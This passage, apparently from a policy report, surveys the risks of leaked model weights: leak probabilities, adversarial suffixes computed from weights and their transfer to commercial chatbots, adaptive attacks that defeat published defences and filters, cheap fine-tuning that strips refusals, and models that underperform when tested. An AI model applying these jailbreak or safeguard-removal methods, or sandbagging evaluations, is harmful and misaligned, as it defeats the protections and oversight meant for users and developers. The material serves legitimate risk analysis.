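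The Stable Diffusion XL weights leaked within weeks, shortly before the planned open release. The leak attracted far less attention than LLaMA's, and the person responsible is not publicly known. The files were small enough to share easily. At 2 bytes per weight, the complete system of 6.6 billion parameters takes up about 13 GB, which downloads in 18 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. It ran on a gaming computer with 8 GB of graphics memory.

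Stability AI was about to release Stable Diffusion XL openly, which gave it little reason to sue over the leak and limited what the leak could add to later misuse. The same was true of the first Stable Diffusion, which appeared on 4chan days before its release in August 2022. A leaker could also think that sharing the file early did little harm. Still, some users wanted to run or modify the model immediately rather than wait for the free version.

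The leak mainly undermined the testing period, since Stability AI could fix any faults in version 1.0 but not in the leaked copies.

### Why wider access makes a leak likely

Since one leak is enough to make a model public, the chances given earlier for a 1% risk per recipient follow from a simple formula. Suppose that each recipient leaks the file with probability *p*, independently of the others. One recipient keeps it private with probability 1 − *p*, two both do so with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* recipients all do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

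1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, or one in a thousand, the results are as follows.

| Recipients | Chance that nobody leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | Over 99.9% |

By the same formula, a developer with 10,000 recipients could keep the overall chance of a leak below 5% only if each recipient's chance of leaking were no more than about 1 in 195,000. An application form probably couldn't select people that reliably.

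Applying the formula to LLaMA requires some guesswork, because the model leaked long before Meta had received all 100,000 requests. If the requests had arrived evenly over the 144 days between the announcements of LLaMA and Llama 2, Meta would have received about 4,000 in the six days before the torrent appeared. If Meta had approved 1,000 people by then, and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in that time, the chance of a leak would have been 63%. With 100 approvals, it would have been only 9.5%, and the leak would suggest that Meta was unlucky or that the people it approved were less reliable than assumed.

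Leaks can't be assumed to be independent when recipients share a copy. Suppose 1,000 researchers work in 100 laboratories, and each laboratory keeps one copy with a 0.1% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is then 9.5%, the same as for 100 separate recipients. The benefit of sharing disappears if a copy is more likely to leak because ten people can reach it.

The assumption that recipients leak independently also fails when one event affects them all. A public campaign to free a model, for example, could tempt many recipients at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a campaign, and that each of 1,000 recipients leaks with probability 0.2% if it happens and never leaks otherwise. Each recipient's average risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak is 43% instead of the 63% it would be if leaks were independent. It is lower because leaks happen only if there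 is a campaign, in which case the chance of at least one is 86%.

Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights, which matters even if they act independently. If one recipient plans to publish the weights and has a 90% chance of doing so, the overall risk is at least 90%, however careful the others are. Admitting more people increases the chance of including someone like that, particularly when a developer has to process thousands of applications quickly.

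## Adversarial examples computed from weights, 2023 to 2026

Someone who downloads a leaked model can use its weights to compute an adversarial example, an input optimised to make the model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. With chatbots, this is usually a short string of odd-looking words and symbols. The attacker adds it to a request that the model would normally refuse, and the model answers. Some strings also work on other models, an effect known as transfer, so a leak could weaken services whose own weights are still secret.

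### How weights help an attacker

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The attacker chooses a reply they want, usually just the opening of a cooperative answer, because a model that begins by agreeing tends to carry on. They then search for the input that makes this opening most likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, express the goal as minimising a loss:

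*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*t* | *x*)

Here *x* is the input, *t* is the target reply, and *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces *t* given *x*. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

The earlier toy model refused whenever its score, 2.93x − 1.88y, was above 3. Suppose it now answers with probability 1 / (1 + e^(score − 3)) instead. For x = 2 and y = 1, the score is 3.98, so the model answers 27% of the time and the loss is 1.30. The attacker can calculate from the weights that, at these inputs, the loss rises by 2.13 per unit of x and falls by 1.37 per unit of y. Lowering x by 0.1 therefore cuts the loss by about 0.21, while raising y by 0.1 cuts it by about 0.14. If the attacker lowers x to 1.6, the chance of an answer rises to 55%.

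Text is harder to optimise because an attacker can't change a word by 0.1. If x had to be a whole number, the next value down would be 1. The calculated fall in the loss for this step is 2.13, which is impossible because the loss starts at only 1.30. The actual fall is 1.17. Because the calculation gives the right direction but not the right size, attackers use the weights to shortlist promising changes, then run the model to see which ones work.

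Figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) imply that finding one short adversarial string takes about 256,000 runs of the model. An attacker who has the weights can do these runs on their own machine, where no host can count or block them.

How well a black-box attacker can guess depends on what the service returns. Some services return the probabilities of possible tokens along with the text, which lets the attacker measure whether a guess made the target reply more likely. If the service returns only text, the attacker learns little from a refusal about how close the guess came.

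### From LLaMA to Vicuna to commercial chatbots

Soon after LLaMA leaked, researchers from UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego used it to build a chatbot called Vicuna. They trained Vicuna in March and April 2023 on conversations people shared through a website called ShareGPT, according to the team's *Vicuna Model Card*. The Decoder's *Vicuna* reports that they used 70,000 conversations, all with ChatGPT.

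LLaMA's licence did not let the Vicuna team pass on Meta's weights, so at first the team published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. If a weight was 2.93 in LLaMA and 2.30 in Vicuna, the published file contained −0.63, which is useless without the original 2.93. People who wanted to run Vicuna had to get LLaMA from Meta or find a leaked copy.

Zou and colleagues computed their strings on Vicuna. They do not say in the main text how they obtained the weights, and there is no evidence that they used a leaked copy. Three of them worked at Carnegie Mellon, whose researchers could apply to Meta for LLaMA. The group also attacked Llama 2, which anyone could use by then.

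The team optimised each string on 25 harmful requests at once, using two sizes of Vicuna. For one string, they also used two sizes of Guanaco, another chatbot built on LLaMA. They then tested the strings on commercial chatbots with 388 other harmful requests, and counted a success when the chatbot made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Target | Request alone | With the string from Vicuna and Guanaco | With at least one of several strings |
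|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The attack mostly failed on Claude 2, though the researchers did get harmful text from it with extra manual work. Claude's chat interface also appeared to filter requests, which may have lowered the success rate. The PaLM 2 figures are less comparable with the others because the researchers sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

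Zou and colleagues thought the strings might have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that strings transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways internally, and that training a stand-in on a target's harmless answers improves transfer. An attacker can collect such answers through ordinary hosted access, without a leak of the target's weights.

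### Attacking the leaked model itself

People who run a leaked model on their own computers rarely need adversarial strings. The first LLaMA had no trained refusals, and people can fine-tune refusals out of other models. Experiments on such models are still useful because they show the most an attacker could hope to gain from a copy.

Results vary widely between models. Zou and colleagues found one string that made the smaller Vicuna comply with 98% of requests they had not used to compute it. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the figure was 84%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that strings computed on the 13-billion-parameter version raised that model's share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. The two studies are hard to compare because the second used a less repetitive set of requests and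 judged answers differently.

Meade and colleagues attribute part of the variation to how developers train models to refuse. Models trained on rankings of better and worse answers, such as Llama 2, resisted the attack. Vicuna, which was trained only to imitate example answers, refused many harmful requests when asked directly but complied easily once the researchers added an adversarial string.

### Attacking the same model behind a service

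If a service runs exactly the weights that leaked, an attacker can compute an adversarial string in private and then use it on the service. In principle the string does not have to transfer to a different model, because the same model given the same input produces the same probabilities. In practice the string may fail if the service adds hidden instructions to each request, runs a filter, stores the weights at lower precision or has moved to a newer version.

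Lower precision seems to give little protection. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested strings on eight fine-tuned models quantised in two ways. Success rates stayed within six percentage points of those for the usual 16-bit versions. Watermarking the models' output also made little difference.

Further training helps more. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) optimised images to make models that take both pictures and text give harmful answers. Given one image, the version of a model used to compute it scored about 87.5% for harmfulness. After the researchers had trained the same model for three times as long, it scored about 40% with the image, not far above the roughly 30% it scored without an attack.

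This suggests that a leaked copy becomes less useful for attacking a service as the developer keeps training the model. The evidence comes from small public models and from images, so it is uncertain how quickly the effect would appear in a large commercial chatbot. A developer that leaves the same version running for months would get no such protection.

### Attacking a fine-tuned relative

Many companies fine-tune an existing model for their own product. Tan and colleagues tested whether the original weights are enough to attack the fine-tuned model. They made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight public models and tried 100 harmful requests.

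The method of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 30% to 70% of the requests, depending on the model, when it used the fine-tuned model's own weights. When it used only the original model's weights, it succeeded on 9% to 40%, which for each model was between a third and just over half of the rate with the fine-tuned weights. A new method designed for transfer succeeded on 63% to 89%, but it also used four other models fine-tuned from the same original, and an attacker would have to find or make those.

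Two other results point to weaker transfer between related models. *Snare* (2026) found that strings computed on a model stopped working after a light form of fine-tuning. That fine-tuning appears to have been part of a defence against such strings, whereas Tan and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming. Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The two share a developer and a design, but neither is a fine-tuned version of the other.

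*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. It found that attacks transferred moderately within the Qwen family of open-weight models. Strings that worked 48% to 61% of the time on a small Qwen model worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger ones.

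Given these results, a leak of an original model is a real concern for products built on it. Such products can appear within weeks, as Vicuna did. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that images optimised on eight close relatives of a model worked almost as well on that model as a direct attack, so an attacker would probably gain more from several leaked versions than from one.

### Attacking an unrelated model

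Experiments that followed the 2023 results found that adversarial examples can transfer between unrelated models, but not reliably. The most alarming interpretation of the 2023 results was that anyone with an open or leaked model could break every chatbot. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) still lists this as a risk, arguing that transparency about one model may reduce the safety of all of them.

Meade and colleagues tried strings computed from the weights of Vicuna and Guanaco on 13 open models and found no consistent transfer. The strings did not increase harmful answers on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. The team reproduced the 2023 success on GPT-3.5 but had little success on GPT-4. They did not rely much on results from commercial models, because the companies could have blocked the published attack or added filters without telling anyone. Zou and colleagues had warned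 the companies before publishing, so a failed attempt in 2024 does not prove that the 2023 figures were wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 models that accept images. Their optimised images always worked on the models used to optimise them and almost never on other models, even when the team optimised an image on eight models at once.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why transfer is so uneven in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, computing 10,000 strings on each of four open models. Inside each model they identified a pattern of activity that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones and leads to refusal. Models were easier to trick into answering requests that activated this pattern weakly. The strings that also worked on requests they weren't computed for were mainly those that suppressed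 the pattern most. Strings from a model that was hard to attack also worked better on an easy one than the reverse, which helps explain why success on one target is a poor guide to success on the next.

Results for recent commercial models conflict. Hofer and colleagues found that strings from the small Qwen model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates overstate how well the strings work in general, because the researchers selected tasks on which the strings had already worked on the small model. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), strings from an open model transferred to a closed one, but the risk of a harmful answer never reached 50%, however much computing the attacker used.

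By contrast, *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 77% on small commercial models such as GPT-5.4-Nano, and 52% on Claude-4.5-Haiku. These are the companies' cheaper models, and the attack is different. Differences in judging may also affect the rates, since *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that weak automatic judges greatly overstate transfer. Such a judge may count an answer as harmful because it sounds cooperative, even when it contains nothing useful.

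Attacks written in readable text can also transfer between models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes using repeated queries to the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B to find conversations that worked on closed frontier models at high rates. Although the researchers didn't compute these attacks from the weights, having a copy of the model let them make as many attempts as they liked without a host watching.

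Images can still mislead current models in other ways. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. This does not contradict the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported, because making a model misidentify a picture is a different goal from making it answer a harmful request. Such errors could still matter for an agent that acts on what it sees.

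### Adaptive attackers and service-side filters

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported were near zero for most of the 12.

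Two of the defences rewrote or marked the prompt so that the model would keep to the user's task. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Defences that trained models on examples of attacks did no better. One failed 96% of the time and another failed every time. A defence that relied on a hidden check failed 76% of the time at first, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

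Few of these successes depended on weights. Nasr and colleagues called gradient methods, which use the calculation described above, "still unreliable" for text and generally recommended other methods. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the contestants together succeeded every time, while an automated search that didn't use weights succeeded 69% of the time.

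Hofer and colleagues compared the two approaches. On the small Qwen model, a search that only sent queries succeeded 45% of the time, against 24% for the gradient method, and it took less than half as long for a single task. Replacing tokens at random worked about as well as using the weights to guide the choice. Against GPT-5, the query-based search succeeded only about 5% of the time, but over four attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. Strings carried over from open models succeeded less than 1% of the time. An attacker who wants to attack a particular service may therefore gain more from an account there than from the weights of an unrelated model.

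A service's filter is usually a separate model that checks requests or answers, so an attacker with the main model's leaked weights cannot compute a string against the filter unless it leaked too. Random-looking strings are also easier to recognise than ordinary sentences, and Meade and colleagues mention several proposed defences that exploit this.

Filters are less effective against attackers who can keep trying. Nasr and colleagues beat three of four filters, including Google's commercial Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Their automated attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which is an unusual advantage. A real service can hide the score and ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. Nasr and colleagues concluded that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks but that adding more of them does not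 solve the problem.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that researchers have done few adaptive tests on agents that browse the web. It cites another team that examined eight prompt-injection defences and bypassed all of them.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Supporters of open access reply that defenders can use the same weights to find and repair weaknesses. *Risk Under Pressure*, for example, compared a model before and after extra safety training. Ready-made attack templates worked about equally well on both versions, but a gradient attack was more successful on the version with the extra training, at every level of compute. Testing with templates alone would have missed this difference.

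Researchers can also use weights to build defences. Tan and colleagues used their analysis of why strings transfer to design protection for fine-tuned models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* surveys tools, some of which check a model's weights for signs of tampering.

Finding a weakness is easier than removing it, though. Models trained on known attacks fail at high rates, which suggests that many repairs cover only the examples the defender had in mind. On their project's web page, Zou and colleagues doubt that developers can ever fully fix the problem, noting that researchers had struggled with similar attacks on image recognition for ten years.

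*AnchorRep* (2026) concludes that strings that work on many different requests result from insufficient safety training and are not inherent to the technology. In its tests, a string computed for one request worked on up to 93% of other requests to Mistral-7B, but on fewer than 1% of those to Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. Vicuna is a poor example of a model that resists such strings, however, because Zou and colleagues had optimised a string on 25 requests together and found that it worked on nearly every request to Vicuna.

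Even a perfect repair would reach only the copies that the developer controls. This matters little to someone who wants harmful answers from a leaked model, but it leaves people exposed if they use a leaked copy, or a product built on one, for honest purposes. If such a model reads someone's email, an attacker can keep using the same hidden instructions against it for as long as it runs.

Defenders of the hosted version have an advantage because they can keep training it, and each round takes it further from the attacker's leaked copy. But the developer had the weights before the leak and could already have run the same tests, or asked outsiders to run them. A leak therefore helps the defence mainly by giving access to researchers the developer had not approved, and they have no licence to use the copy.

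## Removing safeguards and drawing out capabilities, 2023 to 2026

Adversarial examples leave a model's weights unchanged, but people who hold a copy can also change the weights, to stop the model refusing requests or to make it better at a task. Removing refusals is cheap and doesn't have to damage the model's other abilities. Improving the model takes more money and skill, but far less than training one from scratch.

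### Why refusals are a thin layer

A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Safety training comes later and uses much less data. It teaches the model which requests to refuse, but does not erase what the model has already learned about subjects such as chemistry and programming.

Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), called the change made by fine-tuning a "wrapper". They found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive abilities it has hidden. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety training the same way.

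Suppose the toy model from earlier had a second part, with its own weights, that wrote the answers. Lowering the first weight from 2.93 to 2.30, which stopped the refusal, would not have changed the second part. Real models don't separate refusing from answering so neatly, so clumsy retraining can make the answers worse. But someone with the weights can try again from the original file as often as they like.

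### Alpaca and the cost of undoing safety training

In March 2023, the month the LLaMA torrent appeared, Stanford researchers introduced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that followed instructions. They made it for a few hundred dollars by fine-tuning LLaMA on example answers from an OpenAI model. The fine-tuning didn't remove any safeguards, because LLaMA had not been trained to refuse requests. Alpaca mattered because it showed that a small team could cheaply turn raw weights into a usable assistant.

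Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), they undid the safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. That price was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they altered through OpenAI's fine-tuning service without having the weights. The attack also worked on Llama 2.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness. This is true of the model itself, but a host can still screen the examples used to train it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that attackers can design examples to get past this screening. People with a leaked copy don't need to do so, because nobody screens their training examples.

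### How much ability survives

Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. They counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a model that answers every request is of little use if retraining has ruined it. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

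Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Without the limit on lost ability, one alteration that made Qwen3-8B highly compliant cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%. Even harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a company can damage them by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

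Most of these models were small. In preliminary tests of larger ones, Hossain and colleagues got scores of 0.86 for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for one with 70 billion, so size gave no protection.

Size may instead make the problem worse. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated how much dangerous ability a model's refusals were hiding. They multiplied the share of questions on risky subjects that the model answered correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complied with:

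effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 40% and a large one 70%, and that removing the refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. Accuracy multiplied by compliance then rises from 0.02 to 0.38 in the small model, a gap of 0.36, and from 0.035 to 0.665 in the large one, a gap of 0.63. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap also grew with model size in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters.

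The measure is rough. Its questions have four possible answers, so a model that always complies but guesses at random would score about 0.25. The measure also doesn't test whether a model could guide someone through a long practical task.

### Adding ability to a finished model

Removing refusals exposes abilities that a model already has. Better prompts, tools or further training can make it succeed at tasks it used to fail. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by asking how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute *C*′ does without it, then:

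compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

A gain of 5 means that the technique is worth as much, on that test, as five times the training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
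| Generating 100 solutions and having another model choose the best | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning it to follow instructions, with human feedback | More than 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

The last row helps explain why Alpaca seemed so much better than LLaMA. Training a model to follow instructions makes its existing knowledge far easier to use, though it may add little to the model's scores on other tests.

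Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so 1% would be $780,000. Many groups that could never train such a model could afford to improve a stolen or leaked copy.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single one. Each gain applies only to a particular test, and combining two techniques does not necessarily multiply their gains. The estimates may overstate how much newer models can still be improved, because developers now apply many of these techniques themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training. An outsider can therefore probably improve a leaked raw model more than a finished one.

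### Why a test score is a lower bound

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The score shows what the model did with the prompts, tools and computing power the testers chose. Someone who finds a better combination will get a higher score from the same weights.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools or examples often succeed once testers provide better support. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger computing budgets and repeated attempts, but describes its results as a "conservative lower bound" because it used only one simple setup. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), small computing budgets substantially improved an agent's performance on hacking exercises, and repeatedly refining the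 prompt helped more than retrying.

Testers have to finish before a model is released, but whoever holds a leaked copy can also use any technique that researchers publish afterwards. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protections before a model's measured abilities reach the level they consider dangerous.

Models can also underperform during tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may overlook dangerous abilities.

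A low score is therefore weak evidence that a leaked model is safe. A high score also does not prove that a model is dangerous, because some tests reward guessing. On WMDP-Bio, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

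In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its staff tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version to do well in biology and another in cybersecurity.

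They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 without the usual refusals. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version learned to search the web and trained on a mix of public and internal material. OpenAI gave it four main tests.

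| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Diagnosing problems in experts' unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

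On the written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version beat the human experts' baseline of 20%, but did worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered version performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 hacking exercises. It did slightly better than the original on professional-level exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the new version still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps, none of the models succeeded without hints.

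Wallace and colleagues give two reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused these cybersecurity exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It also failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches, which training on hacking did little to fix. Other techniques added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk detection.

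OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the weights. It considered the added risk small, partly because another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

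The study is unusually thorough, but the company that ran it wanted to release the model. Its staff acknowledged that they had used fairly little training data and simple tools, and had not tried restoring the biology texts they had removed from pretraining. They also had not fine-tuned the rival open-weight models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not undermine the conclusion about added risk. A more serious problem, which they also raised, is that many releases could each add a little risk until open models reached a dangerous level.

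Few other developers have published anything similar. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. They first circulated the paper in 2025, so it may not account for models released in 2026. The gpt-oss results are a poor guide to those models, because a more capable model could gain more from the same fine-tuning.

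### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers try to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily undo their safeguards. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

These defences usually perform much better in their developers' own tests than in anyone else's. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps, where each step is one update of the weights.

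Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, and no defended model resisted the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the models still gave harmful answers after tampering.

The defences did better against a weaker attack that used little training and a small share of harmful examples. After the researchers tuned one defence for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could prevent accidental damage or discourage someone who gives up quickly, but it would not stop a determined person with a leaked copy, who can train for longer.

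### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Fine-tuning cannot revive knowledge that a model never learned. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining collection. A more selective version used a second program to keep some of the harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

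The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the biological threat questions that made guessing harder, and their general knowledge did not suffer. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on biological threat texts, the models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models knowledge of biological threats.

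The attacks still took little training in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be a bigger obstacle than the computing. They used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, part of a set of data and tests that had cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would have to find it and judge whether it was correct, and nobody knows how much of it they would need.

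Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The severity of this weakness depends on how much the model helps someone who already has the right document. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. But a model could still explain the document or combine it with others. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model without background knowledge may be a worse research assistant. They knew of no test of this in large models.

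Results also depend on how thoroughly the developer filters the training data. OpenAI used about half as much biology-related data for gpt-oss as for its closed model o4-mini, but the two performed similarly in biology once OpenAI had removed both models' refusals, because half the data was still plenty to learn from. OpenAI saw a possible benefit in this result, since an attacker might gain little by adding the missing texts back.

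More precise filters may work better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model was only as good as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model was as good as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

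The filtered model also needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to recover its medical ability as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. However, relative to the computing spent on their original training, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover. Rathi and Radford also lacked the resources to test models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

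Filtering training data works best for removing specialised knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the data. Toxic language is harder to prevent this way because models can produce it without any special knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, so filtering out material that teaches them would also make the model worse at protecting systems.

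Gaps in a model's knowledge remain after its weights leak, unlike filters that run on a host's servers. A company that sells hosted access may still be reluctant to leave sensitive material out of training, because the model would be less useful to biologists and doctors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving it out and letting trusted customers use the model with a separate database that contains it. If only the weights leaked, anyone who wanted that material would have to find it elsewhere.

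## Recovering training data from weights

A model's weights can retain text from its training data, sometimes word for word, and every leaked copy contains that text too. Leaving a subject out of the training data keeps it out of those copies.

Memorisation means that a model's weights hold a particular piece of training text in some form. Data extraction means getting the model to output it. According to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, researchers usually detect memorisation by extraction and require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches may be common phrases or coincidences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose 50 tokens after comparing news articles with training collections that predated them. Apart from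 direct quotations, they found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that number to be safe.

How much an attacker can recover depends on what they already know. Nasr and colleagues call a passage "extractable" if someone who has never seen the training data can find a prompt that produces it, and "discoverable" if the model produces it when given the words that came just before it in the training data. Suppose a model has memorised an email that ends in a phone number. Someone who has the rest of the email could type it in and get the number, while a stranger might never find the right prompt.

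### The GPT-2 experiment

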